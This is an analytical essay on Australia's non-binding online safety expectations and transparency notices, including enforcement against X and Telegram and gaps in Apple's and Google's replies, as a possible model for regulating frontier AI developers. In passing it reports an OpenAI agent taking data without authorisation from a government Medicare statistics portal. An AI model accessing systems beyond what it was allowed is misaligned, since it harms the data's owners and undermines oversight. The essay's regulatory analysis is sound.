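# Non-binding online safety expectations as a model for overseeing frontier AI

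## Non-binding safety expectations and the question they raise for frontier AI

The Basic Online Safety Expectations (the Expectations) set out what the Australian government wants social media, messaging, gaming and other online services to do to keep Australians safe. A company that falls short of them does not break the law. But Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner (eSafety), can send the company a transparency notice, which legally requires it to report what it does to meet the Expectations. A company that ignores the notice faces a penalty. Governments are now working out how to oversee the developers of the most capable AI models, and one design they could borrow is to set voluntary standards while requiring companies to report on request how they meet them. Whether they should depends a good deal on how this approach worked in Australia.

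Australia's *Online Safety Act 2021* gave the communications minister the power to set the Expectations. Paul Fletcher, then the minister, used it in January 2022 to make the *Online Safety (Basic Online Safety Expectations) Determination 2022*. In May 2024 a later minister, Michelle Rowland, made the *Online Safety (Basic Online Safety Expectations) Amendment Determination 2024*, which added expectations about generative AI and the algorithms that choose what users see. On 25 November 2026 parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act, which requires large technology companies to reduce the risk of harm before it occurs (ABC News, *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk*, 2026).

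### An optional standard and a compulsory question

Soft law means published standards of conduct that carry no legal penalty for breaking them. The Expectations are an example. Under section 45(4) of the Act, nobody can enforce them in court, and eSafety tells companies in its *Basic Online Safety Expectations Regulatory Guidance* (2025) that compliance "is not mandatory". Under most of the Expectations, a company should take "reasonable steps" towards a goal. The government gives examples of such steps but lets each company choose its own.

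Some of the Expectations concern recommender systems, the software that chooses and orders what users see on a platform, such as the posts in a social media feed. According to eSafety's *Recommender Systems* (2026), the platform collects signals about a user, such as clicks, likes and the time spent on a post. It uses these to predict how likely the user is to engage with each new item, gives the item a score, and orders the feed by score. The company decides what the score rewards, such as engagement, time on the app, variety, or a mixture. Under the Expectations, companies have been asked since 2024 to limit how far these systems amplify unlawful or harmful material.

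Now take a video platform whose recommender system serves more and more violent clips to anyone who pauses on one. eSafety sends it a notice, and the platform reports, accurately, that it has taken no steps to stop this. It has answered the notice and failed to meet the Expectations, and it owes no penalty under either. A rival with excellent safeguards that throws its notice in the bin is in the opposite position, and a court can fine it. Answering means replying to a notice fully and truthfully. Meeting means doing what the Expectations ask. Only answering is compulsory. (Separate mandatory codes and standards cover some of the worst material, so the first platform may have other legal problems.)

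The law requires companies to answer eSafety's questions but not to change their products, so the regulator relies mainly on publicity. It can publish a summary of a company's answers and a formal statement that the company has or has not complied with the Expectations. eSafety says on its web page, *Basic Online Safety Expectations*, that it wants researchers, journalists and the public to use this information to scrutinise the industry and so raise safety standards. By April 2026 it had given 27 non-periodic notices, which require one reply about one past period, and eight periodic notices, which require answers to the same questions at regular intervals. Whether a company does more than reply depends on embarrassment or on its fear that stricter law will follow.

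A purely voluntary code doesn't even require companies to reply. Companies choose whether to sign up, and one with something to hide can keep quiet. Besides notices, eSafety can send information requests, which are nearly voluntary because a company that ignores one risks nothing worse than a critical statement from the Commissioner. eSafety had sent seven of these requests by the same date.

A binding duty goes much further than a notice because the penalty applies to the company's conduct. Under a duty of care, a company must take reasonably practicable steps to prevent harm and can be liable if it does not. The maximum fine in Australia's new law is 5% of a company's global revenue, according to ABC News. In its April 2026 response to an independent review of the Act, the Australian Government accepted the duty of care and undertook to keep the broad reporting powers alongside it.

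The halfway design should be easier to enforce than a duty of care. To punish a breach of a duty of care, a regulator has to show that a company's safety measures were inadequate, which can mean a long argument about engineering. Punishing a failure to answer requires showing only that a reply was missing, late or incomplete. The drawback is that winning such a case gets the regulator a reply and perhaps a fine, but leaves the product unchanged.

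### The case for trying it on frontier AI

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) similarly define frontier models as general-purpose systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. OpenAI's strongest current model is an example, but it will stop being one when enough newer models pass it.

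Frontier AI changes faster than parliaments legislate. Schuett and colleagues distinguish two ways of writing safety requirements: high-level principles, such as that frontier systems should be safe and secure, and specific rules, such as a protocol that developers must follow when they test for dangerous capabilities. Specific rules are easier to check but go out of date sooner. The Expectations are closer to principles. The minister can also change them without a new Act, but must first publish a draft, allow at least 30 days for comments and take those comments into account. The amendment that added generative AI followed this process and came 28 months after the original determination. That is a respectable pace for lawmaking, but very slow given how quickly AI changes.

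Regulators also know much less about the technology than the companies that build it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a paper on managing the risks of these models, argues that regulation depends on information, and that a regulator without it may pick the wrong targets or write rules that backfire. The paper lists several ways to get information, including voluntary disclosure, compulsory reporting, audits and protection for whistleblowers. A transparency notice is an unusual form of compulsory reporting because the conduct that companies must report on is itself voluntary.

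The gap in knowledge could widen if pretraining, the stage in which a developer trains a model on an enormous body of data, stops being the main source of progress. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) considers this possibility. While pretraining was the main source, regulators could track computing power to get a fair idea of which developers were approaching new capabilities. They would lose that view if the gains started to come from elsewhere. The paper offers more transparency from the industry as one of its basic remedies.

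On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that acts on computer systems by itself, took information without authorisation from an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. The company told the government in September, as ABC News reported in *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). A notice would probably not have helped, because the regulator would have needed to know what to ask. The report would also have covered a period of at least six months, and the company would have had at least 28 days to write it. Rules for urgent incidents set shorter deadlines, which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, puts at 15 days under California's frontier AI law and 72 hours under New York's, which takes effect in 2027. Notices are better suited to less urgent questions, such as what a developer tests for, how many people work on safety, and what it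 did with last year's findings.

The model also suits frontier AI because there are few developers to oversee. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the law can therefore reach them without a massive increase in the state's capacity. eSafety's 35 notices would have been enough to question every leading developer several times over. The paper also argues that developers could save effort by sharing what they learn about risk, but antitrust law makes it risky for competitors to do this directly, so they need an intermediary. A regulator that already collects the answers could fill that role.

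### Where the fit is poor

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks the companies that sign it to manage four kinds of risk, which METR lists: offensive cyber capabilities, harmful manipulation, loss of control over the model, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Publicity is a weak defence against most of these because it works after the event. A regulator asks about the past year, publishes some months later, and hopes for an improvement by the next round. Online abuse can ruin lives, but it happens every day, and a platform that does badly one year can reduce it the next. After an engineered pandemic, an improvement in the next round may come too late to matter.

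Much of the danger may also arise before a model reaches the public. The Expectations apply to services that people in Australia can use, and they mainly concern the safety of those users. A developer could train a dangerous model and keep it in-house for research, or have it stolen, before it had any users. The 2024 amendments do mention the design and development stages of generative AI, but they address providers of services that use or enable it, and a model still in the laboratory is not obviously part of any service. The Medicare breach also fits poorly with a focus on users' safety, since the victim was a government website and not a customer of OpenAI.

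A frontier AI regulator would also have to consider what it could safely publish. eSafety's influence comes from publishing, and a summary of how a platform handles complaints poses little risk. *Frontier AI Regulation* warns that governments must protect sensitive information about frontier models from hostile actors. The details that would most help outsiders judge a developer, such as exactly how a model failed a weapons test or where the developer's security is weak, are often the ones that would most help an attacker. A frontier version of the notice might have to keep its most informative details confidential, and it would then lose some of the public pressure that is supposed to make the Australian version work.

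The Australian government has chosen something stronger than non-binding expectations for frontier AI. On 10 November 2026 the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced plans for a regulator that would enforce legislated standards on frontier developers, with financial penalties. The plans include independent evaluation of models and security controls throughout development, according to Telecompaper's *Australia plans AI safety regulator and mandatory incident reporting*. This counts only somewhat against the analogy, because the government was responding to the Medicare breach, and a government reacting to a breach seeks penalties whatever its older soft law has achieved.

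### An analogy to test

Nobody appears to have proposed copying the Expectations for frontier models. The nearest idea is in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024). A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The paper suggests that regulators could require developers to submit one when they deploy a frontier model, without having any formal power to penalise the developer or restrict the deployment. Like Australia's Expectations, this would require companies to answer the regulator without requiring them to meet a standard. The paper presents it as a possible interim measure. Officials would gain experience in reviewing safety cases, and would scale up enforcement only if evidence emerged that future models pose serious risk. Unlike the Expectations, the proposal would have developers report at deployment rather than on a past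 period, and it puts more weight on educating the regulator than on informing the public.

Other proposals are closer to binding law. In a submission to the government, the Gradient Institute, an Australian research body, recommended creating an expert agency that could write and potentially enforce rules for frontier model development. eSafety has already used the Expectations to question AI companies, and published findings in March 2026 on its page *Responses to transparency notices*. Those notices concern online safety and do not extend the Expectations to weapons risks or loss of control.

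So the comparison is an analogy, and the record of online platforms can test it in three ways.

The most basic test is whether companies answered eSafety's notices in full and on time. The law gives eSafety real leverage only over these answers. If large companies disregarded the notices anyway, the design is of little use to a regulator facing AI developers of similar size.

It also matters whether the answers are reliable. A company can answer every question and still give a false impression, by counting the wrong thing or describing a policy that its staff seldom apply. A regulator needs evidence from outside the company to catch this, and may have none if all it has is the company's reply.

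The hardest test is whether disclosure changed how companies designed their algorithms. Recommender systems are a good place to look because the design that worries a regulator may also be the one that holds users' attention and earns the company money. They are also the part of a social platform that most resembles a frontier model, because both learn from data, outsiders can see little of how either works, and the company tunes each towards goals it chooses. A change that follows a notice does not by itself show that disclosure caused it. The platform might have altered its feed because of a lawsuit, a law in another country, or because it found that the new version made more money.

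## How Australia's expectations and transparency notices work

The Australian Government's 2022 determination contained 16 sections of expectations, and the 2024 amendment added two more. Some are core expectations, which follow a list in section 46(1) of the *Online Safety Act*. The rest are additional expectations, which the minister chose to include.

Under the core expectations, a company should take reasonable steps to make its service safe, and should consult the eSafety Commissioner about what those steps are. It should also minimise certain material, including cyberbullying of children, intimate images shared without consent, and class 1 material, which is refused a rating under Australia's classification scheme (images of child sexual abuse, for example). The additional expectations cover subjects such as encryption, anonymous accounts and cooperation between platforms.

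The two labels make little practical difference, because eSafety can publish a critical statement about a company that falls short of either kind of expectation but cannot fine it for either. The wording of each expectation matters more. About half of the 18 sections call for "reasonable steps", at least in part. The others simply state what a company will do, for instance that it "will ensure" that users have a clear way to report abuse and will keep records of those reports for five years. It is much harder to judge whether a company's steps against grooming are reasonable than to check whether its app has a report button.

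Neither the Act nor the determination defines "reasonable". eSafety treats it as an objective test of what a reasonable and properly informed person would do, given the harm at stake and current practice. Each company has to be able to justify its choices, whether or not they match the government's examples. Under section 12, a company should keep children away from class 2 material, such as pornography. The 2022 examples of how to do this were age checks and child safety risk assessments. In 2024 the minister changed "age assurance mechanisms" to "appropriate age assurance mechanisms". The change was presumably aimed at websites that simply ask visitors whether they are over 18, but the amendment doesn't define "appropriate".

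A company that runs an encrypted service is expected to detect and address harmful material on it, but not to weaken the encryption. eSafety suggests scanning the parts that end-to-end encryption does not cover, such as profile pictures and group names. Other examples concern management more than technology. Since 2024, these have included assessing whether a business decision will make a service less safe, and eSafety's guidance mentions cuts to safety staff as a decision worth assessing.

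That guidance contains many more examples, and companies should take it into account when they decide how to make their services safe. Because this detail is in the guidance, eSafety can update it without waiting for the minister. It has issued five versions since July 2022, although the fourth only recorded that one tribunal had replaced another.

Because courts cannot penalise a company for breaching an expectation, the government could make the Expectations broad. Australia's binding online safety codes and standards cover particular categories of class 1 and class 2 material. The Expectations also cover hate speech, coordinated pile-ons and dangerous viral stunts. Complying with a code counts in a company's favour but does not prove that it has met an expectation, because a reasonable step may go beyond the legal minimum.

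### What the 2024 provisions leave open

Sections 8A, on generative AI, and 8B, on recommender systems, follow the same pattern. A company should consider users' safety when it designs, introduces and maintains the technology, and should build in safety measures. It should also act in advance to limit how far people can use generative AI to produce unlawful or harmful material, and how far recommender systems amplify such material.

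The Australian Government's 2024 amendment gives four examples of reasonable steps for generative AI. A company could assess and reduce risks at every stage, from design until after release. It could teach users what the technology does and what might go wrong. It could keep unlawful and harmful material out of its training data, and it could make its models detect and block prompts that would produce such material. All four steps are optional, and the minister qualified the last two further with the phrase "to the extent reasonably practicable".

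If an image generator blocks 90 out of every 100 attempts to make a sexual image of a real person, section 8A provides no target for judging whether that is good enough. It also has no rule about who should write the test prompts. eSafety's guidance adds useful suggestions, such as red-teaming (attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses), watermarks on AI-generated material, and model cards (documents describing what a model can do and where it fails), but it sets no pass mark either. Many services also run on a model that another company trained, so they cannot clean the training data. eSafety accepts that the right steps depend on what a company controls.

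For recommender systems, the examples are again risk assessment and user education, plus a way to complain about what the system promotes. A company could also let users opt out of recommendations or choose another kind of feed, "where technically feasible". The main gap is that section 8B sets no baseline for "amplify", so a company can choose whichever comparison suits it. A feed that shows a violent clip to 50,000 people has amplified it compared with a feed that lists posts by date, but perhaps not compared with the average post in the same feed.

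eSafety suggests that a ranking should reward authoritative or varied content as well as engagement, or instead of it, and that people should check posts that are spreading fast. But a company can reject both ideas if it can justify some other approach. Even the opt-out leaves plenty of room, since a company could hide it deep in a settings menu and still point to it as a reasonable step. In September 2026, 28 months after the amendment, the government announced reforms that would let users opt out of algorithmic feeds, according to The Queenslander's *Online gaming giants told to lift safety standards* (2026). It would have had less reason to do so if the voluntary version had worked everywhere.

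### Sending a notice

The vagueness of "reasonable steps" matters less once eSafety issues a notice, because eSafety can use the notice to ask precise questions about those steps. The company must fill in eSafety's template as instructed. It must answer yes-or-no questions with a yes or a no, and if eSafety asks for all the tools it uses to detect grooming, it must list every tool, not just a few examples. Some questions require the company to describe its policies and explain the reasons for them. Others require numbers, such as how many staff work on a problem or how often a tool catches something.

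Before choosing a recipient, the Commissioner must consider several things:

- how many complaints eSafety has received about the service in the past 12 months
- any weaknesses in its safety practices or terms of use
- any earlier breaches of the penalty provisions connected with the Expectations
- whether the company has agreed to report regularly to the government department
- anything else the Commissioner thinks relevant

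The last item gives the Commissioner fairly broad discretion. eSafety says it may consider how many people use a service, whether they include children, risky features such as livestreaming, and evidence from victims, researchers and journalists. It may also consider how little a company has published about its own safety work. Companies that publish specific and meaningful information are less likely to need a notice, so they have some reason to publish it before eSafety asks.

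Periodic notices, issued under section 49 of the Act, require reports at intervals of between six and 24 months, for as long as the Commissioner decides. eSafety gave the first round in July 2024 to Apple, Discord, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Skype, Snap and WhatsApp, according to its *Key Issues Brief* (2026), which staff prepared for a parliamentary hearing. Each company had to report every six months for two years on child sexual exploitation and on sexual extortion, in which an offender threatens to share someone's intimate images. Because the questions stay the same, eSafety can see whether a company has started using a tool it lacked six months earlier.

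eSafety issues non-periodic notices under section 56. They suit a new subject or an industry that eSafety has not yet examined, but each reply covers only one past period, so it cannot show a trend.

Under either section, companies have at least 28 days to reply, counted from the notice or from the end of the reporting period. A company that does not collect a figure and cannot get it should offer the nearest alternative, after checking with eSafety that this is acceptable. It cannot leave a question blank because the answer is commercially secret or covered by a confidentiality clause in a contract with another company. eSafety will not normally drop a notice because a company offers the same information voluntarily, since it wants replies to be consistent and enforceable. A company that fails to reply as required faces a maximum penalty of A$825,000 per contravention.

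A company can challenge the decision to give it a notice, within eSafety or at the Administrative Review Tribunal, an independent body that reconsiders government decisions. X, the social media company, did this after eSafety asked how its chatbot Grok prevented pro-terrorist material, and the tribunal sent the decision back to eSafety. Review protects companies from poorly justified demands, but it can also delay their answers, which matters more when the technology changes every few months.

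The Act also lets eSafety require reports from a whole class of services by making a reporting determination. eSafety's published tallies list no determinations.

### Information requests

An information request is the weaker tool. It comes from section 20 of the determination, so replying to one is itself an expectation. A company that has not replied after 30 days faces no civil penalty, only a possible statement of non-compliance.

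eSafety can use these requests only for certain subjects. It can ask how many complaints a company received about breaches of its terms of use, how quickly the company obeyed eSafety's orders to remove material, and what it does to keep users safe. It can also ask how well a safety measure is performing if the company has announced that measure in public. This is a neat way to follow up a press release. The 2024 amendment added the number of active users in Australia, with children and adults counted separately.

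In late 2024 eSafety used the new power to ask YouTube, Meta, TikTok, Snap, Reddit, Discord and Twitch how many Australian children were on their platforms and how they enforced their own age limits. It collected information from all seven companies, published the findings in February 2025, and later used them in its work on Australia's ban on social media accounts for children under 16. So a request without a penalty can produce useful information, at least when the question is fairly simple. eSafety's ability to follow up with a compulsory notice may have helped.

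### Publication and statements of non-compliance

eSafety can name the companies when it gives the notices, and summarise what it has asked them. Once the replies arrive, it decides what to publish. Each company has to mark anything it wants kept out of the report and give clear reasons, for example that the information is commercially sensitive or that releasing it would endanger the public. eSafety weighs these claims and writes a summary of what it considers suitable.

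Confidentiality therefore keeps information from the public but not from the regulator. If a messaging service scans for phrases common in extortion, eSafety could ask for the list. Publishing the list would teach extortionists what to avoid, but eSafety could still report that the service has one. The arrangement works well if readers trust eSafety's judgment about what to publish. They can't easily check that judgment, because they can't see what eSafety left out.

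According to the government's explanatory memorandum for the Act, publication is meant to encourage improvement by "imposing reputational costs for non-compliance". Most of the reputational damage comes from the reports themselves and how journalists cover them. eSafety can also take the more formal step of publishing a statement of non-compliance on its website.

When eSafety decides whether a company has fallen short, it considers the service's risks, how well the company's safety measures work, the company's resources, any technical obstacles, and any firm plans to improve. It compares the company's answers with other evidence, including its own investigations and academic research. Before eSafety publishes a statement that a company has fallen short, the company can submit evidence that it does comply or argue that the statement should stay private.

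A company can receive a statement of non-compliance for falling short of a single expectation. To receive a statement of compliance, it must have met every relevant expectation at all times during a set period. Few large platforms could plausibly do that, so good companies have little prospect of an official endorsement.

A statement of non-compliance carries no fine, and eSafety seems reluctant to use it. The April 2026 brief records two formal statements, both against X and both about how X had answered eSafety's notices. It mentions none about safety measures that fell short of the Expectations. If someone asks why eSafety has not taken enforcement action over such failures, the brief suggests officials reply that the Expectations are "about transparency rather than enforcement". Where safety gaps persist, eSafety considers the binding codes and standards instead.

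The notices are more useful than their own penalties suggest, because eSafety can use a company's answers when it assesses whether the company has obeyed a code or standard. A company that breaches a direction to comply with a code or standard faces a penalty of up to A$49.5 million. Admitting a weakness in reply to a notice may therefore help eSafety build a case against the company under a different part of the law.

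### Four companies at a time

By mid-April 2026, a little over four years after the Expectations took effect, eSafety had given 27 non-periodic and eight periodic notices, made 11 information requests and published eight reports. A week later, its website put the number of information requests at seven, probably those from 2024. The brief also says that eSafety had recently asked online game companies for their monthly user numbers, and four such requests would explain the difference.

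Each periodic notice calls for four reports over two years, so the 35 notices would produce 59 replies if every recipient answered everything. That is still few compared with the number of social media, messaging, gaming and file-sharing services that Australians can use.

One reason is that eSafety generally considers four recipients appropriate for a non-periodic notice. It says a larger group would take longer to review and would delay the report. At four per round, 27 notices amount to about seven rounds. The limit comes from eSafety's capacity, not the law, and eSafety included eight recipients for the periodic notices.

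From four replies, eSafety can learn that some companies take a precaution that others neglect, but it can't generalise to the whole industry, especially when it picks companies partly because it is already worried about them. Companies outside the four also don't have to report on their practices, and may reasonably expect not to be asked for some time. When eSafety examined AI companion services, it again chose four, and its officials had to prepare an explanation for leaving out ChatGPT and Grok.

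### The gaming notices from start to finish

In the first half of April 2026, eSafety gave non-periodic notices to the companies behind Roblox, Minecraft, Fortnite and Steam. Roblox, Minecraft and Fortnite are games in which players can build things and meet one another. Steam is Valve's online game shop, which has its own chat service. eSafety announced the notices on 22 April, according to Reuters' *Australia asks Roblox, Minecraft to detail child safety measures* (2026).

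The choice followed eSafety's usual criteria. Its research had found that about nine in ten Australian children aged eight to 17 had played online games. eSafety also cited media reports of grooming on all four platforms, and of extremist content that included recreations of mass shootings on Roblox. It was particularly concerned that offenders meet children in a game and then move them to a private messaging service. Online games are also exempt from the ban on social media accounts for under-16s.

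The companies had to explain how they identify, prevent and respond to grooming, sexual extortion, radicalisation, cyberbullying and online hate. The questions covered their systems, staffing and product design. The reporting period ran from 20 March 2025 to 20 March 2026. Roblox introduced age-verified chat in Australia on 3 December 2025, so its reply would cover more than eight months without the feature and more than three months with it.

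eSafety planned to publish a summary in September, and in August said only that the report would come "later this year". It appeared on Friday 2 October 2026. By then almost six months had passed since the notices, and more than 18 since the start of the period they covered. That is quick enough for a parent who wants to know whether a popular game checks ages, provided the company has not changed its policy in the meantime. It would be slow for a fault that a company could introduce and repair within a few weeks.

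eSafety found that some of the platforms had added safety measures since they received the notices, but that significant gaps remained. The Queenslander reported that Minecraft and Fortnite still relied on users to declare their own age. Anyone who claimed to be an adult could use features that eSafety considers high-risk, including chatrooms open to all ages and, in Minecraft, servers that outsiders run without moderation. Roblox and Mojang, the studio that makes Minecraft, had joined several industry schemes against child sexual exploitation. Valve had not. Roblox replied that it had invested heavily in safety, and that no other large platform had adopted mandatory age checks for chat on the same scale.

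The finding about age checks also shows that a notice's reporting period can end too early to capture the effect of a change in the law. Binding rules on age checks for gaming platforms took effect on 9 March 2026, less than two weeks before the period ended, so the replies describe almost entirely what the companies did before the rules applied. eSafety would need newer information to judge whether the companies now comply.

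Binding obligations explain the changes Roblox made after the notices better than the notices themselves do. In August, eSafety secured an enforceable undertaking from the company, a formal promise that a court can enforce. Roblox agreed to make children's accounts private by default, to stop adults from contacting children they do not know without a parent's consent, and to provide accessible ways to report abuse. It had already committed to the first two under the binding codes and standards before eSafety announced the notices in April. eSafety also said that it would test those commitments directly, which goes further than reading the company's own account.

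When the report came out, the Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, told ABC Radio that eSafety would watch what the companies delivered in the coming months and could "always take formal enforcement action if they don't comply". The companies had already answered the notices, and no court can enforce the Expectations, so any action over the gaps described in the report would have to rest on the codes and standards or, for Roblox, on the undertaking.

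## Whether companies answered the notices, and how good their answers were

Most companies answered. By April 2026 eSafety had taken action over four of its 35 notices, which had gone to Google, X and the messaging service Telegram. Another four notices, on gaming, had only just gone out and were not yet due, so the fairer rate is four in 31, or about one in eight. That is a decent record for a regulator questioning companies based overseas. But the figure includes only formal action, and some companies left gaps in their answers without receiving a warning or a fine.

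### Google, X and Telegram

In February 2023 eSafety sent notices about child sexual exploitation to Google, Twitter, TikTok, Twitch and Discord. Google failed to answer several questions and sometimes gave generic information when eSafety had asked for specifics. eSafety gave it a formal warning, which carries no fine.

Twitter's reply was worse, and some of its boxes were blank. Justice Michael Wheelahan set out the details in the Federal Court of Australia's *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp (Civil Penalty)* (2026). Most of the questions in the notice began with a yes-or-no or numerical part and then asked for an explanation. X Corp, which took over Twitter by merger, admitted that it could have answered parts of 14 of the 31 questions more fully. The reply was due on 29 March 2023. eSafety wrote to X eight days later to point out the gaps, and X dealt with them on 5 May.

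eSafety received the answers 37 days late, and the penalty took another three years. By October 2023 eSafety had given X an infringement notice for A$610,500. A company can pay an infringement notice and end the matter, or refuse and leave the regulator to sue. X refused and asked the Federal Court to review eSafety's decision. Twitter had merged into X Corp two weeks before the deadline, and X's barrister, Bret Walker, argued that sanctions could not pass to another company after a merger, the news agency AAP reported in *X Corp's failed court bid avoids 'concerning precedent'*.

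The court rejected X's case in October 2024. The eSafety Commissioner said in a statement that a win for X could have let foreign companies avoid Australian obligations by merging with one another. The Full Federal Court dismissed X's appeal on 31 July 2025.

eSafety had meanwhile sued for a penalty, and that case ended on 21 May 2026. X admitted the breach, and the judge approved a penalty of A$650,000 that the two sides had agreed, plus A$100,000 towards eSafety's legal costs. Together these came to only A$139,500 more than the infringement notice X had refused to pay in 2023, although X also had its own lawyers to pay.

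X had trouble with a second notice, which eSafety gave it in June 2023 and which concerned online hate. In January 2024 eSafety issued a formal statement that X's answer was inaccurate and incomplete, but did not fine it. (X later took a third notice, which covered its chatbot Grok, to a tribunal.)

On 18 March 2024 eSafety asked Telegram about terrorist material and child sexual exploitation, with a deadline of 6 May. Most companies in that round replied on time, according to JURIST's *Australia fines Telegram A$1M for delayed responses to online safety inquiry* (2025). Telegram replied in October, 160 days late. In February 2025 eSafety gave it an infringement notice for A$957,780, and the Commissioner complained that the delay had obstructed her office's work.

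Telegram called the penalty "unfair and disproportionate" and did not pay. In April 2025 it asked the Federal Court to review the matter, arguing that Telegram FZ-LLC, the company eSafety had addressed, was not the provider of the Telegram service, and that eSafety had not properly given it the notice. It dropped the case that November. eSafety said it was considering how to enforce the notice, but its public list of court cases, updated in late July 2026, contained no penalty case over the notice.

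The list did include a different case against Telegram, which eSafety brought under a binding industry standard over videos of terrorist executions and mass shootings. Telegram rejects the allegations. The Reuters journalist Pal (2026), in *Australia*, put the maximum penalty at A$54.6 million, about 66 times the figure eSafety gives for ignoring a notice. Even with this larger penalty at stake, eSafety was still trying to serve Telegram with the court papers in mid-August, Sinha (2026) reported in *Telegram lawsuit held up by Australian regulator's difficulties serving platform*.

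### What a late answer costs

eSafety gives the maximum penalty for failing to answer as A$825,000 per contravention, while some accounts describe it as A$825,000 per day. For a reply as late as Telegram's, a daily maximum would come to A$132 million, so the difference matters.

The X case supports eSafety's version. X's breach lasted 37 days, and the judge accepted that the maximum penalty for the entire breach was A$687,500, presumably the limit for one contravention in 2023. Both sides had agreed on that figure, so a later court might count contraventions differently.

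eSafety does seem to have counted by the day when it set the size of the infringement notice. A$610,500 is exactly 37 times A$16,500, which would fit a fixed charge for each day that X was late. This may be where the daily version comes from. Telegram's notice was for more than A$825,000, so eSafety must have counted more than one contravention there too. That gave Telegram a good reason not to pay. If a court had treated its lateness as a single breach, as in X's case, it could not have fined Telegram as much as the infringement notice demanded.

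Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of about US$350 billion in 2024, or more than A$825,000 a minute. Under the 5% maximum in Australia's new duty of care, a company with that revenue could be fined up to US$17.5 billion. Justice Wheelahan wrote that X's penalty should be near the maximum so that it was "not simply a cost of doing business". But the maximum was A$687,500, which is probably still just a cost of doing business for a company of X's size.

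A penalty per contravention also gives a late company little reason to hurry. If one late reply is one breach, the maximum penalty is the same on the second day as on the 160th. A court may set a lower penalty for a short delay, as it did with X, but that saves the company a few tens of thousands of dollars at most.

Neither company that received an infringement notice paid it, and in more than four years the notices have led to one court-ordered penalty. Yet most companies answered the notices, probably not out of fear of the fine, which is trivial for them. Large companies tend to obey clear legal demands, and few would want to explain in public why they refused to answer questions about child abuse. The penalty is weakest against a company that does not mind the publicity and can afford to litigate. A frontier AI regulator would have only a handful of companies to question, so one such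 refusal would leave a large gap in its knowledge.

eSafety did get something more durable than money from X, namely a ruling that a merger does not cancel a notice. The next company to try that argument should lose much faster.

### The six-monthly reports

The periodic notices are the best evidence of how good the answers were, because eSafety asks the same eight companies the same questions four times. It chose these companies in 2024 partly because many of them had revealed safety problems in earlier answers. Its questions about child sexual exploitation and sexual extortion relate to 12 sections of the Expectations.

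eSafety published the first results in August 2025, the second in February 2026 and the third in July 2026, in each case between six and eight months after the period they described. Skype shut down in May 2025 and dropped out after the second round.

The series leaves out X and Telegram, the two companies with the worst record of answering. This gap matters because Telegram was the third most named service in complaints to eSafety about sexual extortion in the second half of 2025. According to eSafety's *Periodic notice Report 3*, people named Telegram in 558 complaints, compared with 695 for Instagram and 612 for WhatsApp.

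The answers are most useful where eSafety asked about a particular tool on a particular product. One such tool is hash-matching, in which software converts an image into a number, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of images that experts have confirmed as child abuse. According to eSafety's *The first regular report on child sexual exploitation and abuse* (2025), Apple used hash-matching on images in iCloud email but not on images stored in iCloud, and Meta had tools to detect livestreamed abuse on Facebook Live but not in Messenger. A company cannot easily be vague about whether a tool is switched on, and a journalist can understand the answer and question the company about it.

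Some answers also included revealing figures. Snap warns teenagers when they receive a message from someone who may pose a risk. In the third round, it reported that only 0.30% of the Australian teenagers who received a warning clicked to block or report the sender, while 99.64% clicked through to the message. Companies would not normally volunteer such figures when describing their own safety features. If Snap had been asked only whether it had a warning feature, it would have answered yes, and readers would not have learned that almost all the teenagers ignored the warning.

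Inconsistent reporting dates slightly complicate comparisons over time. The first report gives its period as 15 June to 15 December 2024, but eSafety's later web pages give the start as 15 July. The second period began on 1 January 2025, so no report covers the last two weeks of December 2024. These details hardly matter for questions about which tools a company uses, but they affect comparisons of totals, since the first period was either five or six months long.

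### Figures that companies did not supply

Apple could not tell eSafety how many user reports of child sexual exploitation it had received, how long it took to deal with them, or what share of the material its own systems had found. It said it had not been tracking these figures and was setting up processes to measure response times and the share it detected itself. eSafety had also required a full breakdown of safety staff, but Apple gave only a figure of more than 500 content moderators and said responsibility for safety was spread across its product teams.

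Google gave no breakdown of its safety staff either. For YouTube, it said it had no "readily available data" on how long its moderators took to act, how long abuse material stayed up, or how much of it YouTube blocked before anyone else could see it. It did say that its systems had detected 99% of the child sexual exploitation material found on YouTube without a user report, and that most of this was "removed in minutes of being flagged".

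The second fact leaves out the most important part, which is how long a video was online before the system flagged it. Removal time is counted from the flag, so if a video was online for six months before YouTube's software flagged it, and YouTube then deleted it within five minutes, it would count as removed in minutes.

The 99% figure has a similar weakness. It is a share of the material that somebody found, so it doesn't measure how much the service missed. Suppose a service hosts 1,000 abuse videos. Its software finds 99, a user reports one, and nobody notices the other 900. The service can accurately report that its software detected 99% of the material found. eSafety also warned readers not to assume that a service with a higher share of user reports has more abuse material, since it may just have a better report button.

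Fining Apple and Google for these gaps may not have been straightforward. A company must answer a notice only to the extent that it is capable of doing so, and a company that has never recorded a number has at least an arguable defence. The judge in X's case noted that this qualification could have led to extensive argument if X had not admitted the breach. To prove a failure to answer, eSafety may therefore have to show that the company could have given the missing information.

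This gives companies an incentive not to measure a problem, because they then have nothing to disclose. Repeated notices reduce that incentive. Apple could reasonably say in the first round that it had not been keeping count. By the third, it had known the questions for well over a year, so the same excuse would be much weaker. In its snapshots of the second and third rounds, eSafety does not say whether Apple and Google have supplied the missing numbers, and refers readers to an interactive dashboard for the detail. eSafety's *Tech giants are still making minimal efforts to tackle the growing scourge* did name both companies in August 2025 for withholding staff numbers.

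eSafety warned Google in 2023 for giving generic information instead of specifics. Google's answers about YouTube in the first periodic report suggest that the warning had limited effect.

### One question, several measures

Even when every company supplied a number, the numbers often measured different things. eSafety asked what share of child sexual exploitation material each service had detected proactively (before a user reported it). It put the results in one chart, with notes on how each company had calculated its figure.

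| Service | Share detected proactively | What the company counted |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Teams | 99% | Items it had confirmed as abuse material |
| YouTube | 99% | Suspected material found by hash-matching or machine learning |
| Threads (Meta) | 84% | Material that broke a policy which also covers child nudity |
| Snapchat | 67% | Enforcement actions |
| Discord | 60% | Deleted messages |
| WhatsApp | 31% | Banned accounts that no user had reported in the previous 30 days |

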